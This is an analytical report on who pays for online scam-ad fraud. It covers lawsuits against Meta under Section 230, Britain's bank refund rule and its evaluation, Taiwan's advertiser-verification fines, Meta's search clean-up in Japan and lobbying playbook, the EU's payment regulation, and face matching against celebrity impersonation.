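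The investors pointed out that the ads never mentioned the company's shares. Seeborg answered that they wouldn't have joined the groups or bought the shares without the fake endorsements. The 1998 law barred the suit if the false statements mattered to their decision, and otherwise Meta hadn't caused the loss.

The investors may still bring a federal securities claim, but Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead and even harder to win against Meta. In July, another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same reasoning.

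The 1998 law doesn't cover every scam. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three victims from Florida, Georgia and Illinois sued Meta in September 2026 over ads for fraudulent cryptocurrency projects. They also allege that Meta helped create the ads. Their suit may test that theory without being blocked by the 1998 law, since most cryptocurrencies don't trade on a national stock exchange.

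### The advisers whose faces appeared in the ads

On March 24, 2026, the same day he let the *Bouck* investors proceed, Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit by financial advisers whom scammers had impersonated. In one fraud, scammers used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, to promote a Chinese healthcare company. The company then lost about 90% of its market value within minutes.

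The advisers argued that Meta's software had amplified the ads by showing them to the people most likely to respond, not that Meta had helped make them. Seeborg held that Section 230 protects Meta from this claim, because the targeting tools work the same way for every advertiser and only the scammers chose to lie.

The advisers also relied on Section 230's exception for intellectual property, because many states give people a right to control commercial use of their name and face. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to established federal rights such as copyright, patents and trademarks, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). The advisers' state-law claims therefore failed, as did their federal claim for false endorsement. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia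 read the exception more broadly in 2021, when it let a television newsreader sue Facebook over a dating ad that used her picture.

Under the rule that applies in California, Meta would risk liability by ignoring a notice from the owner of a portrait's copyright, usually the photographer, but not by ignoring one from the person in the portrait.

The advisers later dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports that those chats are encrypted and that Meta called the concession "fatal." Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that Seeborg has since described Meta's arguments for dismissal as "very compelling."

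### Suing Meta for breaking a promise

Calise argues instead that Meta broke its contract with its users. That theory comes from a 2009 impersonation case against Yahoo. A woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on the site, and she said a Yahoo employee had promised to remove them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect Yahoo from a claim that it had broken that promise, because the duty came from the promise itself.

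Calise and another user, Anastasia Groschen, point to two passages in Meta's rules. Meta wrote in its 2021 terms of service that "we will take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct, and in its community standards that "we remove content" that defrauds people. A judge dismissed the suit under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit revived the contract claims in 2024, and in September 2025 the same judge found that both passages were clear promises.

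Meta has appealed that finding, arguing that the passages describe a general monitoring policy and that its terms disclaim responsibility for what other people post. Consumer groups supporting the users reply in Jain and Wiley's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the disclaimer covers what scammers do, but that Meta is still responsible for keeping its own promises. The appeal was still under way in August 2026. In September, Meta argued that its terms "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

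Meta's answer seems weaker against the first passage, which commits it to act only on conduct it has learned about. If Meta's software had flagged an advertiser and users had complained, a court that required some response wouldn't be demanding the impossible. But "appropriate action" could mean something short of a ban, so the ads might continue even if the users won.

Judges in the same district disagree about the contract theory. Seeborg rejected contract claims in *Bouck* and *Suddeth*. In the terms he examined in *Suddeth*, Meta said only that it "aims" to protect users from deception, which he didn't consider a promise to do anything specific. So even if Calise wins, a company can reduce its liability under this theory by promising less.

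Scam victims may now have more bargaining power once a judge rejects a platform's Section 230 defence. Under the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling, the platform can't immediately appeal that decision, according to Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026). The cost of a longer lawsuit would give Meta more reason to settle, whether or not the victims' claims are good.

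### Consumer groups and governments

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of nonprofit consumer groups, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in April 2026. It alleges that Meta misled users about its efforts against scams. Local law lets a public interest group sue on consumers' behalf, so no single victim has to find a lawyer. The federation wants damages, any profits Meta made illegally and a court order to change Meta's conduct.

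Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives three reasons to dismiss the suit. The first is that users agreed to bring any dispute in California, so a group can't sue on their behalf in Washington. The second is that Section 230 bars the claim because it is really about how Meta handles other people's ads. The third is that some of the statements were too vague to mislead anyone, especially since Meta tells users that its enforcement "isn't perfect."

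If the argument about location succeeds, Meta's terms would prevent groups from using Washington, D.C.'s consumer law on behalf of Meta's users. The argument could also matter well beyond this case, as the city's highest court is already considering the same question in suits against Hilton and Avis. The federation opposed dismissal in July, arguing that Section 230 doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity," according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

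Governments don't need to find a victim willing to sue, and they can ask for penalties as well as repayment. The consumer affairs commissioner of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. Santa Clara County sued in May 2026, seeking civil penalties, repayment of victims' losses and a court order, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over 'Scam' Advertisements* (2026) reports.

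Civil penalties are the closest thing scam victims have to statutory damages, though the government keeps the money. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court could in theory order Meta to pay $2.5 billion for a million violations. But Section 230 also applies to state-law claims brought by state and local governments. Santa Clara County's outside lawyers have therefore adopted the theory from *Bouck*. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026) says that Meta "actively participates" in creating scam ads through its AI tools.

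Courts outside California have also accepted Meta's usual defence. In Maryland, the owners of a property company sued Meta over ads for houses that scammers had occupied illegally. A federal judge ruled that Section 230 protected Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*.

### When a scam ad also infringes copyright

A fake ad for real goods can harm both the buyer, who never receives the product, and the seller, whose pictures the scammer copied. The sculptor J.L. Cook sued Meta over such ads on Facebook, which she said used creators' images to sell products that never arrived or were far from what the ads promised.

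A federal judge in Northern California refused Meta's request to dismiss her suit because Meta hadn't shown that it qualified for copyright's safe harbour, according to Competition Policy International's *Meta Must Face US Suit Over Facebook Ads*. Calise had also paid for something on Facebook that never arrived, but the same court at first dismissed his suit under Section 230. Meta earned money from both kinds of ad and reviewed them with the same system, so the different rulings at this early stage came from the law.

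Cook's success allowed her case to continue but didn't establish that Meta owed her anything. It also came before *Cox*, which makes it harder for creators to hold Meta liable just for knowing about the ads. Creators still sue. A maker of grooming tools for horses and pets has accused Meta of allowing ads that used pictures from its website to sell counterfeits, according to Law360's *Meta Ads Lifted Images For Knockoff Products, Suit Says*. A customer who bought one of the fakes would have no copyright claim.

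A legal right doesn't guarantee good enforcement, though. According to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Ads For Knock-Offs*, Cook complained that when Facebook removed an ad, others with the same images appeared. Software can match a copied picture fairly easily, so neither technical difficulty nor a lack of legal rights fully explains her experience.

Christian Louboutin, the luxury shoe brand, got much more help from Meta, which joined it in 2023 to sue a man who sold counterfeits through dozens of fake Facebook and Instagram accounts. They won, and the court permanently banned him from Meta's platforms (Romero and Fiore, 2023, *Meta and Christian Louboutin File Joint Lawsuit Against Counterfeiter*). The contrast fits the explanation that enforcement depends on the complainant's power, but two cases are too few to show how Meta usually treats small creators and large brands.

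Meta also sues scammers. In February 2026 it filed suits against advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam who had used celebrities' images to defraud people, according to PPC Land's *Meta sues scam advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam*. These suits may deter some scammers, but they don't make Meta pay for victims' losses.

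## What happened when governments changed who pays for fraud

Scam victims have won little from platforms in court, but governments can change who pays for fraud without a lawsuit. In October 2024, Britain made banks refund most victims of a common type of scam. The same year, Taiwan threatened Meta with fines that could exceed its profits there. These cases test the liability explanation more directly than comparing copyright with fraud does.

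### Britain's refund rule

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the scammer tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Banks already had to refund payments that a customer hadn't approved, but refunds for APP scams were mostly voluntary.

Many large banks had promised such refunds under a code that began in 2019. Banks that had signed it returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Banks that hadn't signed returned 17%, leaving out TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

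Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to follow these rules:

- The victim's bank refunds the money, usually within five business days, and the bank that received it pays half.
- The refund can be up to £85,000, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100.
- A bank can refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, for instance by ignoring a warning, unless a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the scam.
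- The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

If a scammer takes £10,000, the victim's bank and the receiving bank normally lose about £5,000 each. This was a bigger change for receiving banks, which had generally paid victims nothing. These banks hold the "mule" accounts, often in other people's names, that scammers use to collect money.

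### Losses before and after the rule

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule for most transfers, hired the consultancy Frontier to evaluate it. Frontier collected monthly figures from payment firms that handle 95% of Britain's fast bank transfers. It compared the first year of the rule with the period from April to December 2023, and left out the nine months in between because firms were already preparing for it. It also adjusted for the rise in scam losses every summer.

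Victims can take months to realise they have been scammed, so recent scams look rarer than they are. To make the periods comparable, Frontier counted a loss only if the victim reported it within six months.

On this measure, losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Frontier estimates 34,800 fewer scams a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million transferred, so the drop didn't come from people sending less money.

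A fall this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than the rule could have caused it. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier therefore checked whether the firms whose incentive to act had grown the most had also improved the most. The table shows the change in scam payments as a share of all payments.

| | Scam payments received | Scam payments sent by customers |
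|---|---|---|
| Five firms with the highest rates before the rule | Down 52% to 94% | Down 43% to 88% |
| Five firms with the lowest rates before the rule | Down 23% at most | Between down 36% and up 64% |

The liability explanation predicts this pattern, since the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose. But firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year anyway, and those with weak controls had the easiest improvements to make. Bad luck is unlikely to account for the whole pattern, because the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their size, as the best.

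Interviews provide some evidence that the rule contributed to the improvement. At one firm outside the voluntary code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls after seeing how much refunds might cost. The firm bought new machine-learning models, began holding risky payments, and monitored incoming money more closely. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" and said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

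Firms that already gave refunds described smaller changes. One said the rule had helped "accelerate some enhancements" but hadn't changed its direction. The rule made more difference to these firms' work on mule accounts, where their liability was new. Many firms also said they wanted to protect customers and keep their trust. Firms have a reason to say this to an evaluator working for their regulator, so their admissions that money mattered are more convincing.

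Other policies changed at about the same time. Frontier Economics lists three that could have reduced scams:

- More firms began checking that the name on a payment matched the account, though the largest banks had done this since 2020.
- On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule began, a new law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer.
- The Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator, was reviewing how well firms detected fraud and mule accounts.

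The effect of the refund rule is hardest to separate from that of the power to hold payments. Holding a payment gave banks time to stop a scam, and the refund rule gave them a reason to do so. More people were also paying online, and scammers had better AI tools, so losses might have risen without the rule.

Frontier found little evidence of serious harm to honest customers, and the number of fast transfers kept growing. It did find more delays and warnings, mainly for risky payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. This suggests that fraud wasn't simply too hard to detect, because banks under pressure would then mostly have blocked more legitimate payments.

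### Did customers become careless?

The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence that refunds made customers reckless, as some people had predicted before the rule began. Banks refused only about 3% of claims, by value, because the customer had been careless, and another 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. One firm refused over a quarter of its claims because it judged the customer careless, while others refused none for that reason, so the rate depends heavily on each bank's policy. Banks told Frontier that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer hadn't met it. A few also suspected that false claims were rising but couldn't prove it.

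Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and people can't take more risks because of a refund they've never heard of. If more consumers learn about the rule, its effect on their behaviour could grow.

### Refunds without prevention

Some figures suggest that the British rule compensates victims without preventing scams. The Payment Systems Regulator says firms now refund 97% of claims that fall within the rule. But UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that claims for authorised push payment scams rose in 2025, the rule's first full year.

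The rise in claims mostly reflects how UK Finance counts them. It records a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier records it when the victim sent the money. If someone paid a scammer in March 2024 and the bank closed the claim in May 2025, UK Finance counts the scam in 2025, although the payment came before the rule. When Frontier counted by claim date and left out investment scams, which victims are especially slow to report, its figures broadly agreed with UK Finance's.

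The 97% is the share of claims within the rule that banks refunded, so it doesn't measure how much fraud they prevented. Across all APP scams in Frontier's data, the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. But because total losses fell, banks as a group paid out about as much as before.

There is a stronger objection, which is that some of the fraud may have moved. APP scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, cost victims £21 million in 2023 and £60 million in 2025. These losses had been fairly stable before 2023. Frontier couldn't tell how much of the rise the rule had caused, so it calculated the annual costs and benefits both with and without it:

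| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in APP scam losses | +73 |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and paperwork | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit so far** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in scams that sent money abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both added** | **−4 to +8** |

Frontier still thinks the rule probably did more good than harm, because losses would otherwise have grown. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been climbing steadily since early 2023. Most firms included these losses in the figures that showed the 21% fall, so the increase doesn't offset that fall.

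The evaluation is least informative about investment scams, which fake celebrity ads often promote. Victims may take 18 months on average to report these scams, so the data was still missing many that began after October 2024. Slow reporting could also leave these victims without refunds, because they have to tell the bank within 13 months.

The British case is good evidence that some banks could have stopped much more fraud than they did, and fairly good evidence that refunds gave them a reason to. But some of the people Frontier consulted complained that the rule left out the online platforms and phone companies where much of the fraud begins.

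If Olson's theory of collective action is right, banks that now bear these losses will press the platforms to act. In an early sign of pressure, the Payment Systems Regulator has called for "a step-change" from technology and telecoms companies and plans to publish new data on which platforms scammers use. In March 2026 the British government outlined a fraud strategy that would give these companies more responsibility, but critics told The Record that it imposed no substantial obligations on them.

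### Taiwan's ultimatum to Meta

Taiwan put the pressure on platforms directly. Horwitz describes how Meta responded in the last of the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint.

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law that required social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Officials also told Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and officials agreed, but over the following months Meta didn't do enough to satisfy them.

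In 2024 Taiwan toughened its demands, requiring large platforms to verify every advertiser. Meta would pay $180,000 for each scam ad it ran from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and concluded that leaving the market would be cheaper than breaking the rule. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

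The fine was much larger than what an ad earns. As an illustration, we can assume that an unverified ad brings Meta $500 and ignore the cost of losing an honest customer. If Taiwan caught every scam, Meta would do better to block the ad once the chance of fraud passed 0.3%. If Taiwan caught only one scam in ten, that threshold would rise to 2.8%, still far below the 95% Meta usually required before banning an advertiser.

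Most of the penalty's effect came from the threat of it, and Taiwan rarely had to impose it. In 2025 the government fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, a tiny sum for a company that earned roughly $1.9 billion a year from ads there.

This is unusually clear evidence of what motivates Meta. When the penalty rose, Meta went from asking for more time to meeting a deadline, while the company, its software and the market stayed the same. Officials had also widened their demand from financial advertisers to all advertisers, so Meta did more work than it had put off before the threat.

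Singapore also requires verification. Meta's system wouldn't let Horwitz show his get-rich-quick test ads there or in Taiwan, but it accepted every other market he chose. This was one small test, and the system was applying a rule about places without judging the ad, but the result illustrates the effect of the two countries' strict laws.

### Why the ministry reports 96% and Meta 29%

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says the stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94% over about a year. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which measured something different, found that verification reduced scam ads by at most 29%.

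| | Taiwan's ministry | Meta's tests |
|---|---|---|
| What fell | Investment scam ads and impersonation ads | Scam ads in general |
| When | Over about a year | Immediately after verification began |
| Measures in place | Verification, government AI that scans Meta's ads, a public reporting site, and partnerships with companies | Verification |

Both sets of figures could be right. If verification removed 29% of 1,000 investment scam ads, 710 would be left, and Taiwan's other measures would have to remove 670 of those to reach the ministry's 96%. Verification may also work better against investment scams than against other scams, since scammers may be less willing to show identity papers for a fraud that the police will investigate.

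Each side also had a reason to prefer its own figure, since the ministry was defending its policy and a small effect helped Meta argue against verification elsewhere. Meta's figure is probably the better estimate of the initial effect of verification alone. Horwitz doesn't report how the ministry counted ads, but if its count was sound, its figure is the better guide to what Taiwan's whole programme achieved.

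Another Meta analysis suggests why verification has limits. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as many problem ads as verified ones. If that means they were behind two-thirds of these ads, blocking every unverified advertiser would still leave a third. Some scammers would also pass verification, perhaps by renting a verified account.

### Where the blocked ads went

Many advertisers ask Meta to show an ad in several countries and let its software divide the budget among them. When Taiwan's rule blocked an unverified advertiser there, the software showed the ad more often in the other countries. Meta's staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that this "would go for harm as well."

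Suppose a scammer has been spending $300 each in Taiwan, Japan and Thailand. Taiwan blocks the ad, and the software moves the money to the other two countries:

| | Taiwan | Japan | Thailand | Meta's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $300 | $300 | $300 | $900 |
| After | $0 | $450 | $450 | $900 |

In this example, the ad disappears from Taiwan, people in Japan and Thailand see it more often, and Meta loses no revenue. In practice, Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, but not all of it. Because some of the scammer's spending moves to Japan, using Japan as a comparison overstates the drop in Taiwan. The gap between the two countries after the rule is $450, but the scammer's spending in Taiwan fell by only $300.

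Scammers in Britain had to find new ways around the banks, whereas Meta's software automatically shifted scammers' ads from Taiwan to other countries. Meta could have treated an advertiser's refusal to verify in Taiwan as a warning sign and checked that advertiser elsewhere. Some honest businesses that didn't think Taiwan was worth the paperwork would have been checked too, but this would only have delayed them.

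Meta's staff concluded that enforcing verification in only some countries would mostly move scams to others. In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, they warned that the countries receiving the extra scams would probably crack down too. Neither Horwitz nor Meta's spokesman could establish whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

### The price of verifying everyone

Meta's staff estimated that setting up worldwide advertiser verification would cost about $2 billion. The company could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified, including honest businesses that never completed the check. At 2024 sales, 4.8% is $7.9 billion a year, slightly more than Meta earned from its riskiest scam ads.

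Meta was technically able to verify its advertisers. Staff wrote that it could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Since 2018 it had required people who buy political ads in the United States to provide an identity document and a confirmed American address. Rob Leathern, who ran that project, told Horwitz he had expected Meta to extend the checks.

A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, a price described in one document as too expensive. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta turned the supplier down because its process was too slow, regardless of price. Managers also worried that if everyone had to be verified, fewer businesses might pay for Meta's existing subscription, which costs up to $349.99 a month and provides a verified badge and better customer support.

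Meta chose what its staff called a "reactive only" policy. It would lobby against compulsory verification and accept it only where lawmakers required it. In late 2024 staff proposed a voluntary promise to verify everyone, partly so that Meta could "set our own definitions of verification." They planned to announce it in early 2025, but postponed it and then cancelled it after Meta's leaders changed their minds. The documents don't give the reason.

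Google's record complicates the liability explanation, because the company adopted advertiser verification before most governments required it. It announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and it said in 2025 that it had passed 90%. Google may have expected regulation or judged that it was losing too much trust to scams.

Stone denied that Meta tried to stall regulators. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside "other, higher-impact tools." By Meta's figure, most scam ads survived the initial check, which supports his first point. But removing up to 29% of them in a few weeks is still useful, and Meta's staff had written that such checks were "commonly understood to be effective."

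### The search clean-up in Japan

Japan considered a rule like Taiwan's in 2024, when ads promoting fake investments or using fake celebrity endorsements were flooding Facebook and Instagram. Meta began removing more scam ads there, and it also tried to influence what officials would find when they looked for them.

Meta runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search its ads by keyword, and staff realised that Japanese regulators were using it as a simple test for scam ads. Meta's staff listed the words and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to search for scams, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads that came up. They wanted to make scam ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists."

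Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 scam ads a week, and none in the last four days of the project. A member of parliament from the ruling party said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the rule.

Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater." Stone said there was nothing misleading about it, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that when fewer scams appear in the library, there are fewer on the platform. His first point is fair, since nobody in Japan could be cheated by an ad that Meta had deleted. The second holds only if the regulators' searches turn up a representative sample of scam ads. If their usual search terms find 500 of 10,000 scam ads, Meta can delete all 500 and the same searches will find nothing, while 95% of the scams are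 still running.

Meta also began rechecking ads whenever they appeared in a search of the library, which caught some scams that the first check had missed. This is another sign that Meta could detect more fraud when it tried harder, though repeating every check on every ad would cost more.

The clean-up became part of what staff called a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. The playbook set out a timetable for delaying compulsory verification:

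1. A year before a new rule is likely, tell regulators that Meta will introduce voluntary verification, and ask for time to see how it works.
2. After six months, require verification from "new and risky" advertisers.
3. If the government makes verification compulsory anyway, keep asking for an extension.

In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped officials draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter" in place of stricter rules. They coordinated with Google, which also signed it. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues in July 2025 that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments." Google said it had joined voluntarily because the charter would benefit customers. Hong Kong's financial regulators pointed out they had no power to order verification themselves.

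Japan and Hong Kong suggest that a threat of regulation can prompt some enforcement, but that a company will look for the cheapest way to remove the threat. In Taiwan, the fines left no cheaper way to stay in the market than enforcement. The comparison is limited because the places differ in size, law and politics, and because Horwitz doesn't say how much scam ads in Japan declined outside the searches.

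### Europe gives banks a claim against platforms

The European Union is about to combine the British approach with liability for platforms. Under its new Payment Services Regulation, banks will have to refund customers tricked by scammers posing as the bank, usually within 15 business days, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Banks that lack proper fraud prevention will also have to cover customers' losses, as the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains.

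A bank that has paid a refund may be able to recover the money from a platform. The law firm Linklaters says a platform will owe the bank this money if someone has reported the fraudulent content to the platform and it hasn't removed it. Another law firm, Freshfields, describes this as a "right of recourse" against hosting services that store illegal content leading to fraudulent payments. Negotiators discussed wider liability for technology companies but dropped the idea.

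The rule resembles the American copyright system, in which a platform that ignores a valid notice risks paying damages. A platform that ignores a report of a scam in Europe could now face a similar risk for the first time. Giving the claim to banks also helps, because they have fraud teams, lawyers and enough losses to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

But as Linklaters describes the rule, it covers only losses that happen after someone reports a scam and the platform leaves it up. Suppose scammers put up a fake bank page on Monday, and one customer loses €10,000 through it on Tuesday. The bank reports the page on Wednesday, the platform leaves it up, and another customer loses €10,000 on Friday. The platform would owe the bank only for Friday's loss. It could therefore limit its costs by answering reports quickly, without searching for scams itself.

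Fake investment ads may often fall outside the rule as well. If the scammer didn't pose as the bank and the bank had good fraud controls, the bank may owe the customer no refund and so have nothing to recover from the platform. A separate provision may do more about these ads. According to Finextra, a financial news site, it will allow large platforms and search engines to carry ads for financial services only from companies authorised in the customer's country. This provision resembles Taiwan's first law, and it applies before anyone has complained.

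The regulation isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation should apply about 21 months after official publication (Ecovis, *RegRally Insights*, 2026). If it is published in January 2027, banks could begin making claims around October 2028.

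### Meta's 90% target

Meta has voluntarily moved some way towards verifying its advertisers. A company representative told The Media Leader, a trade publication, that verified advertisers brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025. Meta aims to reach 90% by the end of 2026. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses, PPC Land reports. When The Record asked why it wasn't aiming for 100%, the company said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach."

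The target goes further than the "reactive only" policy, because most countries still don't require verification. It is unclear why Meta changed its position. The company announced the target in March 2026, after the Reuters articles, several lawsuits and the European agreement on payments. But the verified share had already risen during 2025, partly because Meta was extending its checks one market at a time. PPC Land reports that Meta began requiring verification for ads about securities in India in June and expanded its checks in Thailand in October.

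Even if Meta reaches 90%, the remaining 10% would be worth about $16 billion a year at 2024 sales, more than twice what the company earned from its riskiest scam ads. Whether that matters depends on how well Meta can identify low-risk businesses.

A target based on revenue also gives most weight to large advertisers, and Meta had been offering some of them voluntary checks for years. In November 2026 a Meta policy director said that 50% of its advertisers were verified, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Those advertisers could account for much more than half of Meta's revenue, because the unverified half probably includes many small and new accounts. In 2022 Meta's staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Stone said Meta routinely shuts such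 accounts down, some on the day they open.

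## How impersonation of famous people and of ordinary people is handled

Scammers impersonate both famous people, such as film stars, and ordinary people, such as dentists. The harm is much the same, and the same software can recognise both. The main difference is how much trouble each victim can cause a platform. A film star has an agent, lawyers and fans whom the platform wants to keep, while a dentist has only the platform's complaint form. Comparing how platforms treat the two groups is therefore a good test of whether a complainant's power affects enforcement.

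The person who loses money is usually an ordinary user, even when the scammer impersonates a celebrity. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). A company that removes fake celebrity ads protects some of these people as well as the celebrities.

### Meta's priority for celebrities and brands

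In 2022 Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers in war zones and sent millions of messages a week, trying to charm people out of their money. Fake celebrities and brands were also spreading on Meta's platforms, and Meta told its staff to focus mainly on those, according to the internal documents that Horwitz describes. One reason, according to a document from that year, was that celebrity and brand scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, which could reduce user engagement and revenue.

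This is strong evidence for the explanation based on complainants' power, though it also involves revenue. A brand can spend its advertising budget elsewhere and a singer can take her fans to another site, but a soldier whose photograph is used on a fake dating profile has no such leverage. Meta may have had other reasons, such as the number of people each kind of scam reached, but Horwitz doesn't report any.

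The priority didn't guarantee good protection. By the first half of 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about misuse of their brands. In April 2025, staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had removed the ads for other reasons.

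### A hundred reports about one account

Ordinary users had to rely mostly on reporting scams themselves. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%.

These figures cover all scam messages, including those that impersonated nobody, and Horwitz gives no comparable figure for complaints from celebrities. The figures show how badly Meta treated ordinary people who complained, but they can't be used to work out how much better it treated famous ones. Meta also had to separate valid reports from mistaken ones, which takes staff or good software.

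In October 2024, a hacker locked a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter out of her Facebook account and posted a fake employment badge with her face on it, announcing that she was "crypto currency certified." She filed several reports and heard nothing for weeks. Meanwhile, the account claimed that she had made a fortune and wanted to share the opportunity with her friends.

Her supervisor asked the national police for help and heard that Meta doesn't usually respond to their reports of hacked accounts. The police told Reuters they regularly raise abuse with platforms, but wouldn't discuss the case. After about a month, Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, called to say he had lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. Dozens of people reported the account, and the recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. By the time Meta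 took the account down, the scammer had defrauded at least four other military colleagues. Meta declined to comment.

The victim's friends had already spotted the fraud, so Meta needed to read the reports and check who controlled the account. Face recognition wouldn't have caught it, because the recruiter's face was on the recruiter's own account. Meta already asked people to prove their identity with an official document before it gave back a compromised account. That same month, it began testing a quicker check that compares a video selfie with the account's profile pictures, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024).

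One case can't show how Meta usually responds to hijacked accounts. But Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam charity, told Horwitz she didn't know of anything Meta had taken down because of a single user report.

### How face matching works

Face matching lets a company look for impersonation without waiting for a complaint. Meta uses it against fake celebrity ads, and YouTube uses it in a tool called likeness detection. Both systems work in four steps:

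1. **Enrolment.** The company gets a reference image of a person. Meta uses the photos on a public figure's Facebook and Instagram profiles. YouTube asks for a government identity document and a short selfie video, and also uses the person's own uploads.
2. **Template.** Software turns the face into a list of numbers that describe its features. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar numbers, even in different lighting. Meta replaces each template every 12 months, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*.
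3. **Comparison.** Meta compares templates only with faces in material that its other software already suspects, such as a possible scam ad. YouTube scans every new video once for all the enrolled faces and immediately discards the data on faces that match nobody enrolled.
4. **Action.** If Meta confirms a match and decides that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. YouTube shows the match to the enrolled person, who can ask for the video's removal or leave it up.

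Like a Content ID match, a face match doesn't establish whether the use was allowed. Celebrities appear in many legitimate ads, so Meta must decide whether a matching ad is a scam. The matches YouTube shows people are sometimes real footage of themselves, and YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire before removing it.

### Fake celebrity ads on Meta

Meta announced its system in October 2024, with a trial that would cover about 50,000 public figures, as MyJoyOnline reported. The company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, so they didn't have to complain, or even know about the scams, to be protected. By September 2025 the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures, but most people still had no such protection.

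Meta says that, in tests, expanding its use of face recognition more than doubled the volume of celebrity scam ads it caught. If so, this supports part of the technical explanation, since fraud became easier to detect once Meta had something to match against.

The effect on users is less clear. In the first half of 2025, reports of celebrity scam ads fell by 22% relative to the number of ads shown. Stone told Reuters that reports of all scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. A 22% fall in each of three successive half-years would compound to about 53%. On these figures, reports of celebrity scam ads didn't fall faster than reports of scam ads in general, though the two measures differ and cover different periods.

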